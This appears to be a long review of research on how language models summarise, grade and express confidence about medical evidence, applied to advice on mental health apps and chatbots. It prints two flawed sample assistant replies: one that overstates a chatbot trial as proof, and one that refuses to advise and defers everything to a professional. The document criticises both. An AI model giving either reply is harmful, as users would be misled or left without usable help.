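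To compare models with people, the researchers used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 40 of 100 expert summaries had a broad conclusion, about 76 of 100 model summaries would. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more.

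Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions drew significantly broader conclusions than the original abstracts. This is a weak reason to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 broad conclusions, compared with 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. They count ChatGPT-4.5 among the models whose conclusions were significantly broader, but its P value of .047 is above the stricter threshold of .025 that they had set to allow for multiple tests.

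A broad conclusion can still be cautious. The percentages measure how far a summary extends a result rather than how confident it is, and some of the broad summaries contained words such as "may" and "suggests". Cochrane's recommended wording for weak evidence, "may reduce symptoms", would probably count as broad here too, because it is in the present tense and mentions no sample. But Cochrane's reviewers use it only after weighing all the trials on a question, and a model that summarises one paper has no such basis for generalising.

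The newer models in the study mostly generalised more than the older ones. This trend may not have continued. The newest of the ten models date from early 2025, and later models have since replaced all ten.

### Asking a model to grade a claim

An assistant can summarize a poor study accurately and still give the user poor evidence, so it also needs to judge how well a claim is supported. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models can do this and whether they contain information about the strength of evidence that doesn't appear in their answers. He used 20,611 medical claims, each graded on a four-level scale from high to very low, and 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

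The experiment relied on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. It had four steps:

1. Run each claim through a model and record the activations at the last word.
2. Use 14,425 of the claims to train a linear estimator, a simple formula that predicts the grade from a weighted sum of those numbers.
3. Test the estimator on 3,093 claims that it has not seen.
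4. Separately, ask the model to rate the evidence for each of the same claims as high, moderate, low or very low.

The median accuracy across models was about 47% for the estimator and about 22% for the model's stated grade, where random guessing would score 25%. The 22% excludes six of the 22 models because, without examples, they nearly always chose the same grade or ignored the format. Showing the models eight graded examples did not help.

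Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that their stated grades do not reflect. The accuracy figures support this less well than they seem to, because the four grades were not equally common. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded low, so answering "low" every time would have been right 49% of the time, slightly more often than the estimator. Likewise, a model's stated grades could score poorly just because it favored an uncommon grade. A model that usually answered "moderate" would score about 25%, and one that usually answered "high" would score about 2%, regardless of how well it could tell strong evidence from weak.

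Better support comes from measures that do not depend on how common each grade is. Given one claim with a particular grade and one without it, the estimator ranked the two correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores also correlated with the true grades at 0.34, while the models' stated grades correlated with them at −0.03. The estimator's scores therefore contained some information about the true grades that was almost entirely missing from the models' answers.

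The signal the estimator found was mostly vocabulary, as Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges. A program that only counted words and fragments of words ranked pairs of claims correctly 79% of the time, better than the estimator did for any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the result for any of them.

It also failed to transfer. He had combined three grading systems, and an estimator trained on two of them scored 52% on the third, where guessing would score 50%. When he trained it on some medical topics and tested it on others, the median score was 58%, but scores on individual topics ranged from 39% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores occurred on topics whose claims all came from one source, where the estimator could succeed by recognising that source's style.

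The origin of the grades is a more serious problem. Only 741 of the 20,611 grades come from expert recommendations or a published catalogue of overturned medical practices. The other 96% come from a database in which software had scored individual trials for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that score and graded the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low, so no single trial could be graded high.

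The models were shown a sentence about a trial's result, usually without the design details that determined its grade. If the sentence said that a drug lowered blood pressure, and 50 good trials had found the same, an expert would rate the evidence high. But the answer key might say "very low" because this trial was poor, and the test would then mark a knowledgeable answer wrong. This could be one reason the two largest models, with 70 billion parameters each, scored only 17% and 12%, while the much smaller Meditron-7B scored 39%. The same pattern could also appear if the models tended to choose different grades.

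The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models' stated grades do not match an automated ranking of trials, but weaker evidence that they can't tell a well-supported treatment from a poorly supported one. Tayebi Arasteh tested no closed commercial models and none with more than 70 billion parameters, so the result can't be extended to the most capable assistants. He also notes that different instructions, or training in how to report grades, might reduce the mismatch.

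He suggests using the estimator to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check. It could do this better than chance, but the median accuracy of its flags was 71%. Flagging every claim would have been right 73% of the time, because 73% of the test claims were weakly supported.

### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

A fairer test gives the model the studies themselves and compares its conclusion with that of experts who read the same studies. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) did this with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compared an outcome under two treatments, and models could answer that it was higher, lower or the same under the first, that the effect was uncertain, or that there was not enough data. The models received the abstract or full text of the relevant studies,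 so they didn't have to search for them.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, with a confidence interval of 56% to 68%. GPT-4.1 was close behind. Random guessing among the five answers would give 20%, so the models had clearly interpreted much of the text correctly. Neither larger models nor those built for step-by-step reasoning were consistently better, and extra training on medical texts made results worse.

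The models were less accurate when the evidence was less certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that, unlike the experts, all the models lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. This is the weakness that would matter most for digital mental health, because a model could summarise ten favourable trials correctly and report that the app works without recognising that comparing it with a waiting list is a flaw they all share.

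Part of the gap may arise because full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and abstracts often leave out the details that reveal bias. The researchers checked that the necessary numbers were available, but a reader can't tell from numbers alone whether participants knew which group they were in. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, so current models may do better than 62.4%.

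*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested newer systems that search the literature themselves. The benchmark has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight agents, running on one laptop, searched two databases of medical research and wrote structured answers. Another language model scored each answer's conclusion, effect estimate, GRADE rating, account of harms and sources.

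In the main test, the agents were free to find the Cochrane review itself, and their average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1. Their most common mistake was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence, which occurred in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent. Of the mismatched answers, 78% were worded too strongly. If that share was similar for every agent, about 15% to 26% of all answers overstated the certainty.

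The average scores were high despite this problem because correct wording earned only 1 of the 10 to 12 available points. An agent could write "reduces" where the evidence supported only "may reduce" and still score about 0.9. That one word may matter more than the exact size of the effect to a reader deciding whether to rely on a treatment.

The agents did much better when they could find the review's judgement than when they had to form their own. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases when the agent had read the review, and in 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. In a harder version with 40 of the questions, Gumus hid the review and cut off the search at the date the reviewers' own search ended. The agents then had to draw conclusions from the original studies, and average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. The size of the fall depends partly on the set-up, because the ranking of the agents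 changed when they had twice as many steps.

Gumus drafted the marking scheme alone, and physicians are still reviewing it. A second language model agreed with the first on 94% of the marking decisions in the main test and confirmed the result about wording, but two models can make the same error. The agents are small enough to run on a laptop, and neither Gumus nor Polzak and colleagues tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better.

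### Confidence in an answer

Many other studies ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, which is different from asking how strong the evidence is. A model could be 95% confident, and correct, that no good trial has tested a certain app. But a model that can't tell when it is guessing is unlikely to warn users reliably that the evidence is weak.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on a range of questions, including trivia, science, logic and reading. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less than their accuracy as questions got harder. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people.

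In one test, researchers isolated this effect by asking models to predict a person's age at death from only their sex and current age. The researchers calculated the true chance of success from official life tables. When the prediction had to fall within one year of the actual age at death, the models reported 34% confidence, but the true chance was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, the models reported 81% confidence, and the true chance was 92%.

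Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were much less overconfident on the life-expectancy questions. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. All 11 models are from the generation of GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and have since been superseded. If later reasoning models kept this advantage, the overall figure of 9 points of overconfidence may now be too high.

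GPT-5, a later model that OpenAI has also replaced, fits this trend. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and reported 81% confidence. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time but reported 91% confidence, and the small open model Mistral-7B reported 99% confidence while getting half the questions wrong.

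The researchers then added warnings that some information might be missing, which hardly changed the models' confidence. They treat this as a failure, but the questions were the same and the models answered them about as accurately as before, so a well-calibrated model should not have become less confident.

In another part of the experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose it in only 16% to 38% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in 19% of cases, half as often as GPT-4o, although GPT-5 was better calibrated on ordinary questions. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave wrong answers with high confidence less often than GPT-4o did (19% of cases against 43%).

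This test may also exaggerate the problem. Removing the right answer doesn't remove any information about the patient, so a model could reasonably treat the question as answerable and choose the closest remaining option. Even so, the models usually picked a wrong treatment or diagnosis when they could have declined. An assistant with the same tendency might choose the most promising of five unsupported apps when it should say that none has good evidence.

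For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial cases in which memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression, and varied how strongly the details pointed to one or the other. Some cases had conflicting details, and others lacked important ones. He gave each case to the small model gpt-4.1-nano in three formats.

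The model's confidence followed the evidence to some extent, averaging 85% when the signs were strong and clear and 64% when they were balanced and incomplete. Overall, the model was too cautious, since it was 94% accurate but only 78% confident. But when the signs moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease and some pointed to depression, its accuracy fell to 44% while its confidence stayed at 73%. That accuracy figure represents four correct answers out of only nine, across three cases. The correct answers also depended on how much weight Nazzal gave each sign, so a doctor might sometimes have agreed with the model in mixed cases.

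The table brings these results together. A calibrated model would have the same figure in both columns.

| Test | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 11 models, all questions | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death within 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| Age at death within 20 years | 81% | 92% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5 | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, same questions | 91% | 78% |
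| Mistral-7B, same questions | 99% | 50% |
| Nazzal, gpt-4.1-nano, cases with a correct answer | 78% | 94% |
| Same model, moderate signs of Alzheimer's with conflicts | 73% | 44% |

A model can score well on average and still be badly wrong about one kind of question. For someone who wants advice about a mental health app, calibration on claims with weak or conflicting support is more informative than calibration on examination questions. Researchers seldom measure either. Gumus cites a review in which only 1.2% of language-model studies in health care had assessed calibration or uncertainty.

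Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that overconfidence comes partly from training on human ratings, as do Michael and colleagues. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to give them. The explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Training can reduce this kind of overconfidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) introduces SuffiCE, a training method that teaches a model to estimate its chance of success from the facts it is given.

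Researchers took questions with known answers and made several versions of each, with different facts left out. A model answered each version ten times. If it was right in two of the ten attempts, its confidence for that version should have been 20%. They then trained the model to predict this success rate before it answered. Because the question stayed the same while the facts changed, the model could not succeed just by learning which questions were hard.

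In one case, a newborn boy has a swollen abdomen, and the diagnosis depends on a biopsy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 20% of attempts but 96% confident when given only the medical history. Adding an X-ray raised its accuracy to 40% and its confidence to 99%. After training, its confidence was about 50% with or without the X-ray and rose to 97% only when the biopsy was included. The model had learned that the biopsy was decisive, though it was still overconfident without it.

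The model improved in the same way on general-knowledge questions that each required three linked facts. Given only the first two facts, the untrained model reported 71% confidence but was right 6% of the time. Training reduced its confidence to 16%.

Li and colleagues measured the overall benefit with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and success. Training lowered it by 20% to 60% for four open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence achieved much of this reduction, but SuffiCE's error was still 5% to 28% lower.

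The method's main limitation for wellbeing advice is that it teaches a model to notice when a fact is missing, such as a biopsy result, but not that ten trials with waiting-list controls are weaker evidence than one trial with a good active control. A similar method might teach this by varying the set of trials instead of the facts, but it would need a reliable answer for each set. A confirmed diagnosis provides that answer in the biopsy case, but most mental health apps have no large, well-controlled trial to show what the right conclusion would have been.

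### Popular claims and well-written ones

A model could also treat a claim as well supported because it is familiar or sounds scientific. None of the experiments above tested this directly. A test would keep the trials the same, vary how often the claim appears in the training text or how skilfully it is written, and check whether the model's stated certainty changes.

Polzak and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of repetition. Models matched the Cochrane reviewers more often when more of the studies supported the reviewers' conclusion. A model that counted studies instead of weighing them would produce this pattern, because it would go wrong whenever one sound trial contradicted several poor ones. But the pattern could also arise because questions on which studies disagree are harder for any reader. The measure is partly circular too, since the researchers used DeepSeek V3, one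 of the models in the test, to decide which studies agreed.

In Tayebi Arasteh's experiment, word counts partly predicted the trials' grades, so vocabulary can reveal something about how a trial was graded. A model that relied on such cues could give too much credit to a poor trial described in the language of a rigorous one. The models showed little sign of doing this when he asked them for a grade, because their answers were almost unrelated to the true grades.

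His collection also lists 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. These would make a good test of whether a model relies on a claim's popularity, because years of favourable writing may support a practice that the best evidence is against. If a model still recommended many of these practices long after the trials appeared, it would probably be relying on how often a claim is repeated.

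Happiness advice is a milder case. A model that followed popularity would recommend a gratitude list first, even though the evidence better supports sending a message of thanks.

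## How an assistant should turn this evidence into advice

Suppose a woman tells a general AI assistant that she has felt a bit low for two weeks and asks whether a meditation app or a chatbot would help. She is working and sleeping normally, has no therapist, and doesn't mention thoughts of harming herself.

An assistant that follows popularity might write:

> Yes! Meditation is a proven way to lift your mood, and millions of people use apps like Calm and Headspace. AI therapy works too. In a clinical trial, a chatbot cut depression symptoms by 51%. If you start with ten minutes a day, you will soon feel better.

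An over-hedged answer might be:

> I'm an AI and can't give medical advice. Some studies suggest that apps and chatbots may help some people, but results are mixed. I'd suggest speaking to a qualified professional before you try anything.

A calibrated answer might be:

> An app or a chatbot may help a little, but I wouldn't expect a big change. In trials, people who got a mental health app ended up about one to one and a half points better on a 27-point depression scale than people who mostly got nothing. The real benefit is probably smaller, and part of it may come from hope and routine. The evidence on chatbots is weaker, so I can't say which would be better for you. Regular walks are a reasonable alternative. If you'd like to try an app or chatbot, you could use a free one most days for three weeks. If it doesn't help, that's common and not your fault. I'd suggest seeing a doctor if you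 still feel low after that, or sooner if you feel worse or can't manage everyday things. If you think about harming yourself, you need urgent help straight away.

| What she needs to know | Popularity-led | Over-hedged | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help? | "Proven" | "May help some people" | "May help a little" |
| How much? | 51% | No figure | 1 to 1.5 points out of 27 |
| Compared with what? | Not given | Not given | Mostly no treatment |
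| Why believe it? | Millions of users, one trial | "Some studies" | Average of many trials, probably too high |
| App or chatbot? | Both | No answer | No clear winner |
| What should she do? | Meditate daily | See a professional first | Try a free one for three weeks |
| What if it fails? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Common, and not her fault |
| When should she get help? | Not mentioned | Before trying anything | If low mood lasts or gets worse |

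The 51% in the popularity-led answer comes from the Therabot trial and includes the improvement that people on the waiting list also had. Most participants were also far more depressed than she is. The number of people who use Calm shows only that it is popular. She may well feel better soon, as the answer promises, because mild low mood often passes, but she would then give the app credit it may not deserve.

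The over-hedged answer contains nothing false, but it doesn't help her choose, because nearly all of it would be equally true of any treatment. It also isn't especially safe, because someone in a crisis would get the same advice as someone who has felt a little low for two weeks.

### The steps behind the calibrated answer

An assistant can reach the calibrated answer in five steps:

1. Identify the claim and the people it applies to.
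2. Find the comparison that matches the user's choice.
3. Discount the result for chance and bias.
4. State the size of the effect and the certainty separately.
5. Weigh cost, risk and alternatives.

The claim is that a person with mild low mood will feel better after a few weeks with an app or chatbot than she would have without it. Much of the best-known evidence is about other outcomes or other people. The trials of Calm and Headspace that found effects of 0.05 and 0.14 measured sleep and anxiety, and the evidence that meditation makes healthy people happier is weak. For chatbots, Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.34 in people with some symptoms or raised risk but only 0.07 in nonclinical samples, and she could belong to either group.

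The right comparison depends on what she would do otherwise. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, advise guideline panels to consider every alternative a doctor might offer, which excludes placebos because doctors don't offer them as care. Similarly, a sham app helps researchers learn why an app works, but she isn't choosing between a real app and a sham. If she would otherwise do nothing, the average effect of 0.28 from the 176 app trials is a fair starting point. If she would otherwise use a free workbook, the comparisons with active controls are more relevant, and in those the average advantage of publicly available apps was 0.01. She can't judge whether an app is better than a chatbot by comparing their pooled results, because those come from different trials with different participants.

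In the calibrated answer, "a little" describes the size of the effect and "may" describes the certainty. "It might help" leaves out the size, so she can't tell whether the assistant means a good chance of a small benefit or a small chance of a large one. In GRADE, "may" indicates low certainty. Reviewers would probably give the evidence for self-guided apps that rating, taking off one level for unblinded self-report and another for unexplained variation between trials.

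A free app mainly takes her time, about 3.5 hours if she uses it ten minutes a day for three weeks. In the 176 trials, about 11.5 people had to use an app for one more to benefit. If three weeks of practice brings that average benefit, the group spends about 40 hours in total for each additional person who improves. Many people would accept that for an activity they enjoy. A subscription also costs money, and the results for Calm and Headspace give no reason to pay for one.

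The three-week limit fits *Depression in adults*, the treatment guideline from NICE, which advises the health service in England. It recommends that clinicians review any treatment for depression two to four weeks after it starts. Clinicians should normally wait the same interval before following up with people who have mild symptoms and don't want treatment.

### How far to discount one trial

Suppose the assistant finds one trial of the app she has in mind, with 35 people in each group and a reported effect of 0.6, or 3 points on the PHQ-9. Small trials that attract attention tend to overestimate effects, so the assistant should expect the true effect to be lower. It can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much lower.

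The calculation starts with a prior, which describes what one would expect of such a product before seeing the trial. Suppose the prior has an average effect of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that about 95% of similar products have true effects between −0.24 and 0.54. The new estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the trial result:

new estimate = (prior average ÷ s² + trial result ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

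The prior has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The small trial reported an effect of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.24. The prior's weight is 1 ÷ 0.2², or 25, and the trial's is 1 ÷ 0.24², or 17.4. The new estimate is the weighted average, (25 × 0.15 + 17.4 × 0.6) ÷ 42.4, or about 0.33. This reduces the reported 3 points on the PHQ-9 to 1.7, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 3.2.

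A trial with about 310 people in each group would have a standard error of 0.08 and a weight of 156. If it also reported an effect of 0.6, it would move the estimate most of the way there, to about 0.54, while the small trial moves it less than half of the way.

We have to choose the prior because the data don't determine it. A prior average of 0.15 is about midway between the effect of apps in general (0.28) and the advantage of publicly available apps over active controls (0.01). Other priors are defensible, and the table shows how they change the result.

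| Prior | Average | Standard deviation | After the small trial | After the large trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used above | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Sceptical: most products do almost nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Average of the 176 app trials | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Wide spread, as in the review of publicly available apps | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

After the small trial, a sceptic expects a benefit of less than half a PHQ-9 point, while someone who starts with the wide prior expects 2.7 points. Their estimates are much closer after the large trial. When only small trials exist, an assistant should therefore check whether its advice would change under another reasonable prior. Trying a free app for three weeks is sensible under all four priors, but paying for a year's subscription is sensible only under the more optimistic ones.

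The wide prior is probably wider than it should be, because part of the spread between app trials comes from their different control groups and flaws rather than from differences between the products. The assistant must also avoid counting a trial twice, which happens when the meta-analysis behind the prior already includes it. Counting one trial twice makes little difference in a meta-analysis of 176 trials, but it could matter a lot in one of eight.

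This discount corrects only for chance. If the large trial used a waiting list and unblinded self-report, its small standard error doesn't make it less biased. One remedy is to subtract the expected bias from the result and add the uncertainty about that bias to the standard error. Suppose the bias averages 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The large trial's result falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and its standard error rises from 0.08 to √(0.08² + 0.15²), or 0.17. With the original prior, the large trial's estimate falls from 0.54 to 0.32, and the small trial's falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

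The 0.15 figure is also an assumption. In the app meta-analyses, effects were between 0.13 and 0.42 larger against passive controls than against other controls. Part of that gap comes from a real benefit of the alternative treatments, so not all of it should count as bias. But even a moderate allowance for bias removes most of the large trial's advantage over the small one.

### A hundred articles about one trial

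Suppose a hundred websites report the small trial. If the assistant counted each report as an independent trial, the combined standard error would shrink from 0.24 to 0.024. The estimate would rise from 0.33 to 0.59, with a 95% range of only 0.55 to 0.64. The assistant would be almost certain of a large benefit because of one trial with 70 participants.

An observation supports a claim only if we would be less likely to see it if the claim were false. Once the trial has reported an effect of 0.6, journalists will write much the same article whether the true effect is 0.6 or zero, so their articles add no evidence beyond the trial itself.

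A formula for averaging correlated estimates shows the same thing. If n reports have errors that correlate at r, they are worth this many independent reports:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A hundred exact copies of a report have a correlation of 1 and count as one report. If the correlation is 0.9, because a few writers checked the data or asked another expert, the hundred count as 1.1 independent reports. They would add much more if some described a second trial, but the new evidence would then come from that trial.

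Repetition can also mislead. Journalists prefer striking results, so someone who learns about apps from the news hears mostly about the trials that overestimated the benefits. Systematic reviews can also draw on the same evidence. The Huang and Sohn reviews of chatbots share ten trials, so their agreement is not two independent findings.

An assistant with web search should trace each article to its trial and count the trials. It shouldn't rely on its own impression of how strong the evidence is, because the evidence grades from the open-weight models that Tayebi Arasteh tested had almost no relation to the true grades.

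### Certainty of evidence and strength of a recommendation

GRADE separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, which people often merge. Certainty is how sure one can be of an effect. Strength is how sure one can be that following the recommendation does more good than harm, and it also depends on side effects, effort, cost, and what the person values.

Lima and colleagues explain the two levels of strength. A strong recommendation means that almost all fully informed people would choose the option. A weak or conditional recommendation means that most would, but a minority with different values would not. Low certainty usually allows only a weak recommendation, because someone who doubts the benefit can rarely be sure that it outweighs the drawbacks. Lima and colleagues call a strong recommendation on weak evidence a warning sign, with four exceptions:

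- the condition is life-threatening;
- the benefit is uncertain but the harm is certain;
- two options are equally good and one is cheaper or less harmful;
- the harm could be catastrophic.

For the woman with low mood, low-certainty evidence and a small downside support a conditional recommendation to try a free app if the idea appeals to her. If she mentioned suicidal thoughts, the assistant should firmly tell her to get urgent help, even without a trial of that exact advice. The exception for equally good options might also justify firmly advising her not to pay for an app, but only if free and paid apps are equivalent, which a failure to find a difference doesn't establish.

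In NICE's advice, the strength of a recommendation can differ widely from the certainty of the evidence behind it. The last two rows of the table come from NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* (2023), and the others come from the depression guideline.

| Option | View of the evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| St John's wort, for less severe depression | May be of benefit | Do not prescribe or advise it |
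| Light therapy, for winter depression | Uncertain | Explain the uncertainty to people who want to try it |
| Regular physical activity, for wellbeing | Consensus of the committee | Tell people it could help |
| Space from Depression, an online CBT course | May reduce symptoms | Use with a trained practitioner while researchers collect more evidence |
| Wysa, a chatbot app | Limited | Use only in approved research |

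St John's wort has some evidence in its favour, but doses and preparations vary, and it can interact seriously with other medicines, including hormonal contraceptives. Physical activity gets more favourable advice, based on a consensus, because it is cheap and good for people's health anyway. Ranking the options by evidence alone would ignore these risks and benefits.

NICE shows the strength of a recommendation through its wording rather than GRADE's labels, as an older NICE manual, *Process and methods*, explains. This reads more naturally, but a cautious verb doesn't show whether the committee doubted the evidence or thought patients would want different things. An assistant that passes on NICE's advice should therefore explain the reason for the caution.

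An assistant should also check that a guideline's advice concerns the same product the user is asking about. For less severe depression, NICE suggests considering guided self-help first, but that includes six to eight sessions of support from a trained practitioner. Group mindfulness and meditation is seventh on NICE's list, after group exercise. The order reflects cost and practicality as well as effectiveness, so it doesn't rank the options by evidence alone. The mindfulness option usually means eight group sessions with trained leaders, so this recommendation gives little support to a meditation app used alone.

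NICE's advice on digital products also rests partly on weak comparisons, because most of the comparative studies behind it used a waiting list or usual care. The committee required a therapist's support and asked for more data instead of waiting for better trials. It originally recommended three products. NICE removed Beating the Blues in February 2024 because its maker had stopped trading, and Deprexis in January 2025 because it was no longer available in the UK. The evidence for these products hadn't changed, but an assistant that relied on the 2023 list would now recommend two courses that British patients can't get.

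The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) starts by telling people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment. It acknowledges that products built for mental health may offer some support, notes the lack of large, high-quality trials, and cites studies suggesting that some non-AI wellness tools can be safe and helpful when used as intended. It does not give this first recommendation a GRADE rating.

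In GRADE's terms, this is a strong recommendation based on uncertain evidence. The potential for catastrophic harm can justify it, since the advisory cites unsafe conversations with vulnerable people about suicide and eating disorders. The case is weaker for people with mild low mood. The advisory says these tools may suit people who use them alongside "an ongoing therapeutic relationship", but many people turn to an app because they have no therapist. The American Psychological Association itself lists cost and a shortage of providers among the reasons.

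eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* describes a later guide from the association that is closer to what an assistant needs. It suggests using AI to organise thoughts, explore evidence-based coping strategies and prepare for appointments, but not to replace a professional.

### When weak evidence is enough

An assistant can reasonably recommend cheap, safe activities without much proof that they work. If a free app does nothing, the user has lost a few hours. Researchers will never test most of the thousands of apps on sale, and an assistant that waited for good trials would have almost nothing to suggest. NICE already accepts this reasoning for walking and gardening.

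If each strategy in the 2023 happiness review gives one person in 11.5 an extra benefit, and the chances are independent, someone who tries five has a 37% chance that at least one helps. Most people would gain nothing from the five that they wouldn't have gained anyway. That is less encouraging than Til Wykes's suggestion, in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions to the review, that people might treat the strategies as "a game of chance", since one of them will probably help.

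Before a user starts meditating, an assistant should mention that it may not help her. Wykes warns that meditation takes time and money, and that failure can damage people's self-esteem and their belief in their own abilities. Someone who has read that meditation is "proven" may blame herself if it doesn't work. If she knows that most users notice little change, she can stop and try something else.

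Weak advice can also delay better treatment. The harm from a delay depends on how ill the person is, so the same app can be a reasonable suggestion for mild low mood and a poor one for severe depression. Setting a date to check progress limits the delay in both cases, but only if the person keeps to it, and a general assistant may not be able to remind her.

Honesty about weak evidence could make an app less effective, because some of the benefit probably comes from hope, which a lukewarm recommendation may weaken. If expectation accounts for half of the average effect of 0.28, and cautious wording removes half of that, a user would lose 0.07 standard deviations, or about a third of a PHQ-9 point. This is a quarter of the app's benefit, but it is still small in absolute terms. Overstating the benefit does harm beyond one conversation, because users can't tell which treatments are proven if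 an assistant describes every practice that way.

### What is known about harm

An assistant also needs evidence to conclude that an app is safe, and few trials have collected it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 app trials reported adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% got worse. This doesn't show that the apps harmed them, because a similar share of people in the British trial of AI advice got worse after only discussing a hobby.

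*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of harm from chatbots. It covers 119 articles and classifies the kind of evidence in each.

| Topic | Articles | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and editorials, no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Mostly tests of replies to invented cases |
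| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Mostly surveys at a single point in time |
| Psychosis | 7 | Six theoretical articles and one test with simulated users |

The tests with invented cases show that chatbots can respond badly to a person in crisis, but not how often this happens in real conversations or what users do next. The best experimental evidence is about thinking skills. People who had delegated a task to a chatbot performed worse on later tasks, which matters for students but has little to do with low mood.

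The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret, because lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots more. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In an experiment with 981 people, the amount of chatbot use researchers assigned had no significant effect, but people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that existing problems explain at least part of the link, and that people who ask a chatbot for help with their mood may be more likely than others to become dependent on one.

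Diel and colleagues say they found no randomised trials of harm, although they describe the 981-person study as one. They left out articles about benefits, did not assess the quality of the studies they included, and warn readers not to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. An assistant should apply the same standard to harm as to benefit and say that chatbots "may" make some vulnerable people worse. For most people with mild low mood, a short list of warning signs is more useful than a general warning. The list might include hiding chatbot use, preferring the chatbot to friends, or feeling worse after using it.

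### What happens when an adviser admits uncertainty

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which words such as "might" and "perhaps" lowered people's trust, while "definitely" and "without doubt" raised it even when the answer was wrong. An assistant that sounds certain can therefore gain more trust than its evidence justifies.

Warnings lower trust too. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. People who saw them trusted the models less and were less willing to follow their advice or share health details. But they felt no more confident about deciding when to use a model.

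A general warning applies equally to good and bad advice, which may explain this result. If an assistant adds "AI can make mistakes" to every reply, the user should trust all of them slightly less, but she can't tell which ones are less reliable. Stating how certain each claim is could work better, because the assistant could use "may" for the meditation app and "probably" for a claim with stronger evidence. The experiment measured attitudes rather than behaviour, so it can't show whether anyone would have made better choices.

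Lower trust doesn't necessarily make people less willing to act. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment in which about 1,700 people read material that raised or lowered their trust in science. Trust averaged 5.0 in the high-trust group and 4.3 in the low-trust group, but the groups were equally willing to keep their distance from others and wash their hands. The high-trust group was slightly less willing to wear a mask or get vaccinated. The experiment measured intentions about infectious disease, and trust in science as a whole is different from trust in one recommendation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that admitting uncertainty necessarily makes people less likely to use a helpful practice.

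Citing a study isn't enough to keep an assistant's advice from making users overconfident. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments found that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they only weakly support the claim. If an assistant links to a small trial of a meditation app, it should say in the same sentence that the trial compared the app with a waiting list. Otherwise the link may undo the caution the assistant meant to convey by writing "may".

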